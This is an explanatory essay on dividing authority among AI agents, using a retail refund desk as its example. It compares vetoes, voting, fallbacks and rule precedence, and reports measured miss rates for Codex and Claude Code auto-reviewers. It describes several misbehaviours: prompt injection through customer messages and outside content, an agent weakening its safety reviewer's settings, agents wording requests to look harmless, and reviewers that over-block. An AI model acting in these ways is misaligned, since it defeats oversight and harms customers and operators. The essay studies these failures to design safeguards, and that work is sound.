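*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that enforces a division of powers among agents. An agent can give permissions to the agents it creates, but never to itself, and a new agent's permissions cannot exceed its creator's. The model that reviews risky actions has no tools, so it can't carry out what it approves. L3M is written in Lean, a language that can check mathematical proofs, and the researchers proved both limits on permissions. The proofs cover individual checks, but no theorem shows that a whole session is safe.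 L3M also doesn't stop a person from giving one agent too much power.

An approval can also lose its conditions as agents pass it along, even if none of them lies. The safety agent might tell the orchestrator that the refund is fine if the customer enters the code. The orchestrator then tells the task agent only that the safety agent has approved the refund, and the task agent tells the executor to pay.

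The executor should therefore treat a relayed approval only as a report that someone approved something, and check with the approver before paying. This applies even when an agent that is usually right reports that "the manager said yes". In practice, the executor looks up the original approval in the gate's record and compares its hash with the form. L3M protects messages between agents in a related way. The software, rather than the sending agent, fills in the sender's name, so a task agent can't sign as the safety agent.

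### When the checker makes the same mistake

Separating proposal from approval helps little when a formally independent approver makes the same mistakes as the proposer. A task agent and a safety agent that run on the same model may both find a forged receipt convincing. Such correlated errors also make votes among agents less reliable. L3M's reviewer is open to this problem because it runs on the proposing agent's model unless someone has configured a smaller one.

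The shared weakness may lie in the information the reviewer receives rather than in the model. L3M's reviewer sees the action, its details and the proposing agent's stated reason. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the reason can leave out where a value came from. If the task agent writes "refund to the customer's card" and omits that the card was added today, even a much better reviewer could miss the danger, so the safety agent should read the account history itself.

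Code and language models tend to fail differently, which is a good reason to use both. A fixed rule may miss a forbidden request worded unusually, which a model would recognize, while a model may be misled by a confident claim of authority that has no effect on a rule. Jing suggests letting models judge questions of context while code makes the final decision on anything a list can cover, but has not tested the combination.

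Limiting what one agent can tell another also helps. A customer's message might contain hidden instructions to the agents, and if the task agent and the safety agent both read it, both might obey. L3M can give such text to a temporary agent that has no permissions and may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Each answer carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information, so hidden instructions could still cause a wrong answer, but a single answer could not convey a card number.

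The same limit can protect private data. Some of the 20 harmful proposals a day expose it, and an agent that both reads a customer's internal file and writes to the customer can easily reveal something by accident. The retailer could instead have one agent read the file and choose among "pay", "refuse", "send a code" and "ask a person", and have another, which never sees the file, write the reply. With four choices, at most two bits per decision pass from the file to the reply. Both limits hold only if nothing else carries information between the agents, including how long an answer takes.

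### Who can change the safety agent

A task agent that can't approve a refund might still be able to change what the safety agent objects to. A separate NIST control bars ordinary users from disabling, circumventing or altering security controls. At the refund desk, the task agent is the ordinary user.

The task agent could lower the safety agent's sensitivity without having bad intentions. It has to deal with the customers delayed by the safety agent's 49 false alarms a day, and could make an honest-looking case that the safety agent is too strict. If the safety agent then caught only 45% of harmful proposals instead of 90%, it would miss nine more a day, adding 900 units of losses. Eliminating every false alarm would save only 49 × 2 = 98 units. The task agent would see the happier customers immediately, but the fraud might not be discovered for weeks.

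"Settings" has to include anything that affects the safety agent's judgement: its prompt, its model, its memory, the list of trusted accounts and the time it has to respond. The task agent can report that the safety agent seems too strict, but a person decides whether to change the settings. Ideally a second person confirms the change, since an employee who can edit the safety agent without approval can bypass every other separation of powers in the system.

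In Jing's design, the gate, its policy and the log are outside the area where the agent can write. Jing also stored hashes of the gate and the policy elsewhere, so that any change would show. This precaution was reasonable, because during one experiment with the sandbox switched off, two test attacks unexpectedly reached the live system and deleted a protected file. An automatic check detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file.

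### Letting agents write the rules

Some researchers would give agents a larger share of power. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes three branches modeled on a government. Agents form the legislature, which debates and votes on rules and publishes them as smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, a shared public record. Ordinary software forms the executive and acts only within those contracts. People form the judiciary. Every agent has a human owner, who can lose money if the agent misbehaves. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) had earlier worked through a similar division on paper for international payments.

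Through the legislature, agents can set budgets, deadlines and quality standards for a job, but only people can change the rules for judging the agents' performance. The safety agent's settings need the same protection. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that if the human judges are corrupt and most of the agents are hostile, nothing in the design is left to stop them.

AgentCity is still a proposal. It presents 25 predictions and a plan for experiments with up to 1,000 agents, but no results from those experiments. The only completed tests were pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts, which showed that the experiment could run. In the full version, a fixed decision program would stand in for the human judges, so even a success would be weak evidence of how human judges would behave.

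A single retailer has little need for a legislature, because it owns all three of its agents and can write their rules itself. AgentCity is meant for agents with different owners, none of whom can impose rules on the rest. The retailer would face that situation if customers began sending their own agents to argue for refunds.

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) tests a more modest division in a system where a coding agent repeatedly tries to improve a program. In one version, the agent also chose which earlier attempts to build on, what to record in the shared notes and when to change direction. In the other, a separate part of the system made those choices. Separation raised the average score from 0.639 to 0.760 on a signal-processing task and from 2.6253 to 2.6340 on a geometry puzzle where there was little room to improve. The undivided version used 19% to 28% more tokens because the agent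 kept rereading a growing history. The evidence is thin, with three runs per version on each task, and it concerns program quality, not safety. But it suggests that dividing powers need not make a system slower or worse at its job.

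## Letting one agent override another

The simplest way to decide how much an objection counts is a fixed ranking, in which one agent's decision always overrides another's. If the safety agent outranks the task agent, its flag stops the coffee machine refund even though the customer has nine years of good history.

There is a strong case for a fixed ranking. It settles conflicts in almost no time, without a debate or a vote. The result is predictable, so the task agent can stop preparing refunds that the gate will block. A fixed ranking is also easy to audit, because an auditor who finds a bad payment only has to check whether the safety agent objected and whether the gate enforced the objection.

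The best argument for an override is that some harm can't be undone. A retailer that wrongly blocks a refund today can pay it tomorrow, but it will rarely get money back from a thief, and it can't recall private data it has sent to a stranger. When only one of two possible mistakes is reversible, it makes sense to let the agent that guards against the irreversible one override the other. The argument weakens if blocking also does lasting damage, as when an honest customer leaves for good. The retailer's penalties (100 for a missed harm, 2 for a false block) imply that this seldom happens.

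### Veto, fallback and strict priority

A veto leaves the system doing nothing. That works for a refund, which can wait, but not for an aircraft in flight, where an override has to replace the action it stops with another.

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture for this purpose in the 1990s. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a much simpler one, which engineers can check thoroughly, is the backup. A monitor watches the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it. Engineers can then use a complex controller they only partly understand, provided that the monitor and the simple controller both work. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the control laws of the older 747.

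At the refund desk, the task agent is the complex controller, and the fallback is an action the retailer has approved in advance, such as holding the refund and sending a code to the phone number on file. Because the safety agent can only switch to this action, it never has to check a refund it rewrote itself. The retailer needs to choose the fallback carefully, because a thief who controls the account might be able to spend a refund sent to the old gift card, even though that card looks safer than the new one.

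Strict priority ranks goals instead of agents. The system compares its options on safety first and considers the customer only to break ties. Applied literally, this rule would make the system block all 1,000 proposals a day and lose 1,960 units, because every payment carries some risk and a block carries none. In a workable version, the system picks the best option for the customer among those with less than, say, a 2% chance of harm.

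Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues (2026), in *S5-SHB Agent*, built a smart home that combines these forms. Its ten agents look after matters such as fire safety, health, security and energy, and they conflict when two of them send different commands to the same device. The system settles the conflict in stages:

1. If one command comes from the safety agent, that command wins unconditionally.
2. Otherwise a language model chooses, using the sensor readings and the residents' preferences.
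3. If the model fails, the system scores each agent. Its record of accepted commands and past conflicts counts for 60%, and a fixed priority for 40%.
4. As a last resort, the higher fixed priority wins, so health (0.9) beats energy (0.6).

Below all this, simple rules in the devices work much like Sha's reserve controller, responding to smoke, gas and flooding even when every language model is offline. Residents can trade comfort against energy use, but nobody can change the safety thresholds.

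In ten simulated sessions, half of them with injected faults, the system accepted all 3,916 of its agents' decisions. This is weak evidence, because the system can accept a wrong decision. Rangila and colleagues don't report how many conflicts occurred or how often the safety agent was wrong. When one agent has an unconditional override, the others can't correct its mistakes. For example, if a faulty smoke detector leads the safety agent to unlock the front door, the security agent cannot keep the door locked.

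### When the safety agent gives no answer

A ranking also has to specify what happens when the top-ranked agent crashes or runs out of time. A similar problem arises in controlling access to files and databases, where several policies may apply to one request and disagree. XACML 3.0, a language for writing such policies published by the standards body OASIS, includes standard rules for combining their results. Each policy returns Permit, Deny, or Not Applicable, or it returns Indeterminate if an error prevents an answer.

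The rules work equally well on agents. For the coffee machine refund, the task and advisory agents return Permit and the safety agent returns Deny. Deny-overrides blocks the refund because one Deny is enough, while permit-overrides pays it because one Permit is enough. First-applicable takes the first Permit or Deny in a list, so the result depends on the list's order. Two other rules, permit-unless-deny and deny-unless-permit, never return Indeterminate.

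| Rule | Safety agent returns Deny | Safety agent gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, safety agent listed first | Deny | Indeterminate |
| First-applicable, task agent listed first | Permit | Permit |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit |

Permit-unless-deny needs the most caution because it works exactly like a safety veto until the safety agent crashes, and then it approves every payment. Deny-unless-permit is less strict than it sounds, because the task agent's own Permit satisfies it. To make it strict, the retailer has to leave the other agents off the list, so that only the safety agent's Permit counts and its silence means Deny. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that builds on XACML, keeps all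 of these rules.

When a check returns Indeterminate, the executor has no decision to follow, so it needs an instruction for that case. It can fail closed, which means stopping, or fail open, which means going ahead. Suppose the safety agent fails at random on 1% of proposals, or ten a day. Failing open lets through 0.2 harmful proposals a day, for a loss of 20 units, while failing closed blocks 9.8 harmless ones, for a loss of 19.6.

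So the choice between failing open and failing closed hardly matters when failures are random. But fraudsters can cause failures on purpose. If a very long message makes the safety agent time out, they will learn to send long messages, and the losses of a desk that fails open will rise toward the 2,000 units a day it would lose with no check. Retrying and then failing closed is the better default.

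### Higher, later and more specific rules

Sometimes agents clash because their instructions contradict each other. Lawyers have old maxims for conflicting laws. A higher law beats a lower one (*lex superior*), a later law beats an earlier one (*lex posterior*), and a specific law beats a general one (*lex specialis*).

The refund policy and the customer service memo conflict over damaged goods. If the finance director issued the policy and outranks the head of customer service, the policy takes precedence. If the same person issued both, the memo takes precedence because it is newer. Specificity is less helpful here, since the memo is more specific about the goods and the policy is more specific about where the money may go.

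The maxims can also contradict one another. When an old, specific law conflicts with a new, general one, courts often, but not always, keep the old one as an exception. A retailer can avoid this problem by setting the order in which the maxims apply, for example rank first, then specificity, then date. Code can compare ranks and dates if every instruction includes its issuer and date. Deciding which of two instructions is more specific takes judgment, so those cases should go to whoever owns the policy.

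OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions mainly by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally defaults that any of them can change. When two instructions have equal rank, the later one normally takes precedence. At the refund desk, the retailer is the developer and the customer is the user, so a customer can't talk the agent out of the refund policy.

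A veto should be enforced in the gate's code, because the task agent may not obey one it receives as text. Under the Model Spec, text from a tool has no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives it some. This is a sensible defense against hidden commands in web pages, but it also means that the safety agent's objection has no authority by default if it reaches the task agent as tool output. Training a model to follow such a ranking doesn't ensure that it will. OpenAI's gpt-oss models had that training and still often broke the ranking in the WhoWins tests.

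According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A task agent that followed this order would report that it could not refund the coffee machine within the policy instead of looking for a loophole. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published.

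### The Überlingen collision

Two authorities can do more damage than one bad one if nobody has settled which ranks higher. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two planes. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

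Each crew could receive orders from an air traffic controller in Zurich and from TCAS, an onboard device that detects a likely collision and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The controller noticed the danger too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew kept obeying the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after TCAS first told the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew had reported its descent to Zurich only 13 seconds before the impact.

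Either ranking would probably have prevented the crash if both crews had followed it, but one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* recounts the investigators' conclusion that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller's plan might have worked too. The aircraft met at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed at its assigned 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

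The crews had no settled rule to follow. BFU found that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a reader could easily take to mean that the controller had priority. American rules already put TCAS first, but International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules did not address the conflict, according to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people missed each other by about 35 feet after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS.

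In November 2003 ICAO adopted a rule that when an aircraft's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) orders a climb or descent, that order takes precedence over the air traffic controller's instruction. MiGFlug reports that the rule now applies everywhere. The override takes effect only when a collision is seconds away and there is no time to talk, and the controller remains in charge of everything else.

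A ranking would not have fixed everything. The BFU also blamed the air navigation company because it had for years tolerated a single controller working the quiet night hours while the other rested. And the controller did not know what TCAS had ordered. A refund desk could have the same problem. If the gate blocks the refund to the new card and the orchestrator isn't notified, the orchestrator might ask another agent to send store credit to the same suspicious account. Every agent working on the case should therefore be notified of a block.

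### What a veto costs

In the refund case, the safety agent flags 67 proposals a day, and its veto blocks them all. The agent misses 2 of the 20 harmful proposals, a loss of 200 units, and blocks 49 harmless ones, a loss of 98. The total loss is 298 units, compared with 2,000 with no check.

Giving the advisory agent a veto as well would make the retailer worse off. If either agent can block a proposal, the system misses only the 0.8 harmful proposals that neither flags, at a cost of 80 units. But it now blocks 142.1 harmless ones, at a cost of 284.2 units, so the total rises to about 364 units.

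Giving the advisory agent a second veto would block only the 94.3 proposals that it alone flags. Of these, 1.2 are harmful, or 1.3%, which is below the roughly 2% chance of harm at which blocking a proposal breaks even. By comparison, 27% of the proposals that the safety agent flags are harmful. It also matters a great deal which agent holds the veto. If the advisory agent held the only one, the system would miss 8 harmful proposals and block 98 harmless ones, for a loss of 996 units.

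These results depend on the penalty for a false block. In the table below, only that penalty varies, and the penalty for a missed harm stays at 100.

| Cost of a false block | No check | Safety veto | Either agent may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 249 | 222 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 298 | 364 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,180 | 2,922 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 2,160 | 5,764 |

If a false block costs less than about 1.3 units, two vetoes are best. From there up to about 37 units, a single safety veto is best, and above that the retailer should pay everyone and accept the fraud. The designer therefore needs to estimate the cost of blocking an honest customer before deciding how many vetoes to grant. A rough estimate will do, because a single veto is best over a wide range of costs.

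### Harms that both agents miss

So far the agents' errors have been independent. If the advisory agent instead missed the same two harmful proposals as the safety agent, a second veto would prevent no further harm, and with the same false blocks the loss would be 484 units.

*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule much like the double veto on 82,332 network traffic records. Two agents rated how serious a threat each record posed on a four-level scale. When they disagreed, the system took the more severe rating. The agents were simple statistical classifiers, not language models. One combined the votes of 500 decision trees, and the other looked up the five most similar past cases.

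Averaging the two agents' probabilities underrated the severity of 4.80% of the records. Taking the more severe rating instead cut that to 2.18%, while the share of exactly correct ratings fell only from 80.8% to 79.4%. A further step sent about 7% of the records to a human analyst. This reduced the dangerous errors to 1.70%, assuming the analyst was always right, but the share of exactly correct ratings fell to 73.6%.

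Of the 1,793 dangerous errors that remained after the override, 1,625 (90.6%) occurred when both agents agreed. McDonnell and colleagues correctly present this as a blind spot in any system that reacts to disagreement. But the percentage is high mostly because an override that fixes nearly all the errors made in disagreement leaves mainly errors made in agreement. Similarly, in the refund case, every harm that gets past the double veto is one that both agents missed, even though their errors are independent.

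A better sign of trouble is how often both agents were wrong about the same record. This happened in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent. The agents used quite different methods, but they had learned from the same data and looked at the same 30 features of each record.

Replacing the second agent with a third kind of classifier made the pair disagree more and lowered dangerous errors by 0.64 percentage points. The same replacement on hospital readmission records made the pair agree more and raised dangerous errors by 3.1 points. So a designer can't assume that a different kind of agent will make different mistakes, and has to measure whether it does.

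The study also gives a reason to be cautious about adding agents. A single well-chosen classifier, CatBoost, performed as well as the two agents with the override, making dangerous errors on 2.13% of the records and rating 79.5% exactly right. However, it did not give analysts a list of doubtful cases.

### Reviewers that can block coding agents

The vetoes with the best published error rates are those of models that review coding agents' actions. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can both run commands on a user's computer. Each used to request the user's approval before any risky action, and users came to approve nearly everything. Both companies now let a second model approve or block such actions.

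*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a separate agent approves or denies the main agent's actions outside the sandbox. The roles are separate because training pushes the main agent to finish the task, so it tends to treat an approval step as another obstacle. Out of 10,000 typical actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the main agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

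Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer with two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic hides the coding agent's own messages from the reviewer so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In tests, including those messages and the tools' results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked for.

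A later report, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describes more tests. In one, researchers replaced one approval prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the reviewer caught 89%. In another, the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to fool the reviewer.

| Reviewer | Test cases | Dangerous actions missed |
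|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic attacks using hidden instructions | 0.7% |
| Anthropic | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Anthropic | Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% |

The tests differ too much to say which company has the better reviewer. The 17% is the most relevant figure for ordinary use, because those actions really happened, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite their history. Likewise, a customer who passes verification has not proved that the new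 card is theirs.

Reviewers rarely block actions they should allow. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. OpenAI's reviewer denied about 0.9% of the requests it reviewed, and some of those denials were surely correct.

Whether Anthropic's second stage is worth adding depends on the penalties. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. At the refund desk, those rates would lead to penalties of about 299 units a day, almost the same as with the safety agent's veto. Both stages together missed 17% and blocked 0.4%, which would raise the total to about 348. The second stage would spare 79 honest customers a day but let through two more harmful proposals. It is clearly worth having for a coding agent that acts hundreds of times an hour and seldom does anything dangerous. For this retailer, it would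 lower the total only if the penalty for a false block were more than about 2.6 units.

The reviewer has done worse in outside tests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes one with 128 scenarios, which varied factors such as the risk of an action and how many objects it could affect. The reviewer let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the rest. Some got through because Claude Code doesn't send edits inside the user's own project to the reviewer. But even among the kinds of action it does examine, the reviewer missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the agent's authority.

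In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs attacked both products with instructions hidden in outside content. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts without a reviewer and 5.83% with one. The reduction is useful but well short of the 99.3% detection rate in OpenAI's own tests. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with a reviewer, but Anthropic's reviewer contributed little to that result, because the average success rate without it was only 0.09%. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

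Neither reviewer can stop an action it doesn't see. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could word a request to look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox. They do not present the reviewer as protection against such an agent.

### Vetoes that cost their holder nothing

A common objection to a veto is that the agent holding it faces no penalty for using it. The safety agent's mandate doesn't count the honest customers it turns away, so it blocks when in doubt. A language model isn't paid or reprimanded, but it will behave much like a person with that mandate if its developers test it only on missed harms.

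The first remedy is to limit what the veto covers. OpenAI's reviewer judges only actions that would leave the sandbox, about 7% of all actions. *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox's boundary rather than train the reviewer to approve actions without scrutiny. The retailer could restrict the safety agent's veto to payments to new destinations, account changes and messages containing personal data. An ordinary refund to the original card would then go through even if the customer's tone seemed suspicious.

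The safety agent should also have to give reasons that someone can check, such as "The email address changed three days ago and the money would go to a new card." The gate could send back a vague reason such as "This looks risky." Both coding reviewers return their reasons to the agent they have blocked, though an agent that knows why it was blocked can look for a way around. OpenAI instructs Codex not to seek the same result by another route, and stops its turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Anthropic involves a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. The retailer should keep the detailed reasons from the customer, who may be the thief.

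A block does less damage when it comes with a safer alternative. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex finds an acceptable one after more than half of denials. If the refund desk could resolve half of its 49 false blocks, for example by sending a code to the customer's phone, the loss from those blocks would fall from 98 units to 49, and the total daily loss would fall to 249. A missing answer should be treated differently from a refusal. OpenAI tells Codex that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe, so the sensible response is to try again.

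Finally, a denial should be open to appeal. A Codex user can approve a denied action for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer sees the approval but can still refuse. Claude Code's reviewer never approves some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who insists has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The refund desk needs a strict standard for appeals, because thieves will appeal too. Releasing a single harmful proposal would cost the retailer more than it would save by reversing a whole day's false blocks. An appeal should therefore fail if it only repeats the request, however politely, and succeed only if it adds evidence that the safety agent did not have, such as the correct code sent to a phone number that has been on the account for years.

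## Deciding by vote or consensus

Under a safety veto, one agent's mistake is enough to pay a thief or turn away an honest customer. A vote spreads the decision over several agents, so that no single agent's mistake determines the outcome. This works only if the agents seldom make the same mistakes. At the refund desk, a simple majority vote costs the retailer about three times as much as the veto.

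### Thresholds and discussion

Under majority rule, an option wins with more than half the votes. A supermajority rule sets a higher threshold, often two-thirds, and unanimity requires every vote. In weighted voting, some agents' votes count more than others'.

The designer also has to choose whether approving an action or blocking it requires the votes. If every agent must agree to pay a refund, any one of them can veto it, but if every agent must agree to block a refund, the task agent can push any refund through by voting for it.

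Whether the agents talk first is a separate choice. In a plain vote, they don't discuss the decision. Under a consensus rule, they talk until enough of them agree, which can again mean a majority, a supermajority or everyone. Many systems combine the two: the agents talk for a few rounds and then vote.

There is a good theoretical case for simple majorities. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets a short list of conditions. As List and Pettit explain in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, these include giving all votes equal weight and treating both options alike. The two conditions suit an election, but a refund desk has little reason to accept either, because one of its agents is much better than the others at spotting fraud, and paying a thief costs fifty times as much as blocking an honest customer.

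### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for voting on questions of fact is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three agents examine the photograph of the cracked coffee machine to decide whether it is genuine, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. With five such agents the figure is 94.2%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

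The theorem has three main assumptions. The agents must answer the same question, and it must have a correct answer. Each agent must be competent, meaning right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time. The agents must also be independent, so that one agent's error does not make another's more likely.

In its simplest form, the theorem also assumes that all voters are equally accurate. If one agent is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, and the retailer would do better to ask the best agent alone.

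Overall accuracy can also be a misleading measure of competence. The task agent always votes to pay, so it is right about all 980 harmless proposals and wrong about all 20 harmful ones. Its overall accuracy is 98%, compared with 94.9% for the safety agent, yet its vote carries no information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) includes a version of the theorem that excludes such voters by requiring a judge to be right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent.

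### The refund case by majority vote

Because the task agent always votes for its own proposal, majority rule blocks a refund only when both other agents object. Both object to 54% of the harmful proposals (10.8 of 20). The 9.2 harmful proposals that get through cost 920 units, and the 4.9 harmless ones that the vote blocks cost 9.8. The total is about 930 units a day, compared with 298 under the safety veto.

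The majority makes about 14 mistakes a day, while the veto makes 51. But most of the majority's mistakes are missed harms, and nearly all of the veto's are false blocks. Condorcet's theorem is about how often a group is right, so it is a poor guide when one kind of mistake is far more serious than the other.

The table below compares the rules. In the last column, the advisory agent still flags 12 harmful proposals a day, but all of them are among the 18 that the safety agent flags. The two agents' false alarms remain independent.

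| Rule | Harmful proposals missed | Harmless proposals blocked | Daily loss | Daily loss if the advisory agent catches nothing new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety veto | 2 | 49 | 298 | 298 |
| Unanimity to pay | 0.8 | 142.1 | 364 | 484 |
| Majority | 9.2 | 4.9 | 930 | 810 |
| Unanimity to block | 20 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Requiring unanimity to pay works like the double veto, so overlapping errors make it worse. They make the majority rule slightly better, because that rule relies on the two agents objecting to the same harmful proposals, which they now do 12 times a day instead of 10.8. Before worrying about overlapping errors, a designer should check whether they help or hurt the chosen rule.

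Weighted voting can at best match the safety veto in this case. The chance that a proposal is harmful is 69% when both agents flag it, 14% when only the safety agent does, 1.3% when only the advisory agent does, and 0.1% when neither does. Blocking is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above roughly 2%, so the best rule is to block every proposal the safety agent flags and no others. A weighted vote produces this result only if the safety agent has more votes than the other two agents combined, which is equivalent to giving it a veto.

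The majority rule does better when false blocks are expensive. If each one cost 20 units instead of 2, the majority rule would lose 1,018 units a day and the veto would lose 1,180. The majority rule is the best of the four when a false block costs between about 16 and 220 units. So a retailer that loses 40 units for every honest customer it blocks should block only the refunds that both agents flag, rather than pay everyone.

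### Errors that voters share

Software engineers ran into the problem of shared errors long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The method is reliable only to the extent that different versions fail on different inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126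 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight versions failed at once.

The instructions told students not to discuss the project, but program versions from different universities still failed on the same inputs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, which isn't true once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. People working separately get the same parts of a problem wrong because some parts are harder than others.

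Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations suggest when they assume that versions fail independently, but they did not conclude that it is useless. The method is attracting interest again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Machines can share errors even when they are programmed correctly. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing after takeoff from Bilbao with 109 people on board. Three sensors measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The wing stalls if this angle gets too large, so the flight computers push the nose down first. BFU (2015) reports that two of the sensors froze at nearly the same angle, and the computers used those two by default. As the aircraft flew faster,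 the angle that counted as dangerous fell below the frozen readings, and the computers pushed the nose down.

The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the captain stopped the descent by pulling back fully on the sidestick. About a minute after the descent began, the computers rejected the only working sensor because the two frozen ones outvoted it. The crew later tried switching off the unit connected to the working sensor, but this changed nothing. Nearly an hour after the dive, they switched off one of the units with a frozen sensor, and the aircraft flew normally again. Nobody was hurt.

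Such failures are rare. Airbus' *Overspeed event with crew take-over and OEB49 application* reports only this one in more than 300 million flight hours with that arrangement of sensors. Airbus has since introduced sensors that are less likely to stick and software that can detect several sensors stuck at matching values. It also added a separate watchdog that switches off the protection if it doesn't fit the aircraft's behavior. The watchdog is the best model for a refund desk because it draws on a different kind of evidence. A code sent to the customer's phone would also do this, unlike a fourth agent reading the same chat.

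Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

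These percentages don't apply directly to refunds. When the only options are to pay or to block, two agents that are both wrong always agree, so the useful measure is how often both are wrong about the same case. Part of the similarity may also come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two good models could both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Still, the pattern suggests that buying a model from another company is not a reliable way to get an independent second opinion.

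Copies of one model are likely to be worse voters, because they may all make the same mistake. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at once and asked them to build a game, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. The shared name did no harm, but a panel of 30 identical safety agents might all be fooled by the same forged receipt.

Secret ballots stop one voter from influencing another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, voters can still err together because they share misleading evidence or ways of thinking. Suppose 10% of photographs are misleading, and each agent judges only 20% of those correctly, but 90% of the rest. Each agent is then right 83% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 92.3% of the time. Because the same photographs tend to mislead all three, the majority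 is right only 88.5% of the time. It judges 97.2% of the ordinary photographs correctly, but only 10.4% of the misleading ones.

Adding more agents brings the first of these percentages close to 100% and the second close to zero, so the group's accuracy levels off at 90%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved more generally that, under defensible assumptions, large groups do better than small ones but are still fallible.

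### When one agent knows more than the rest

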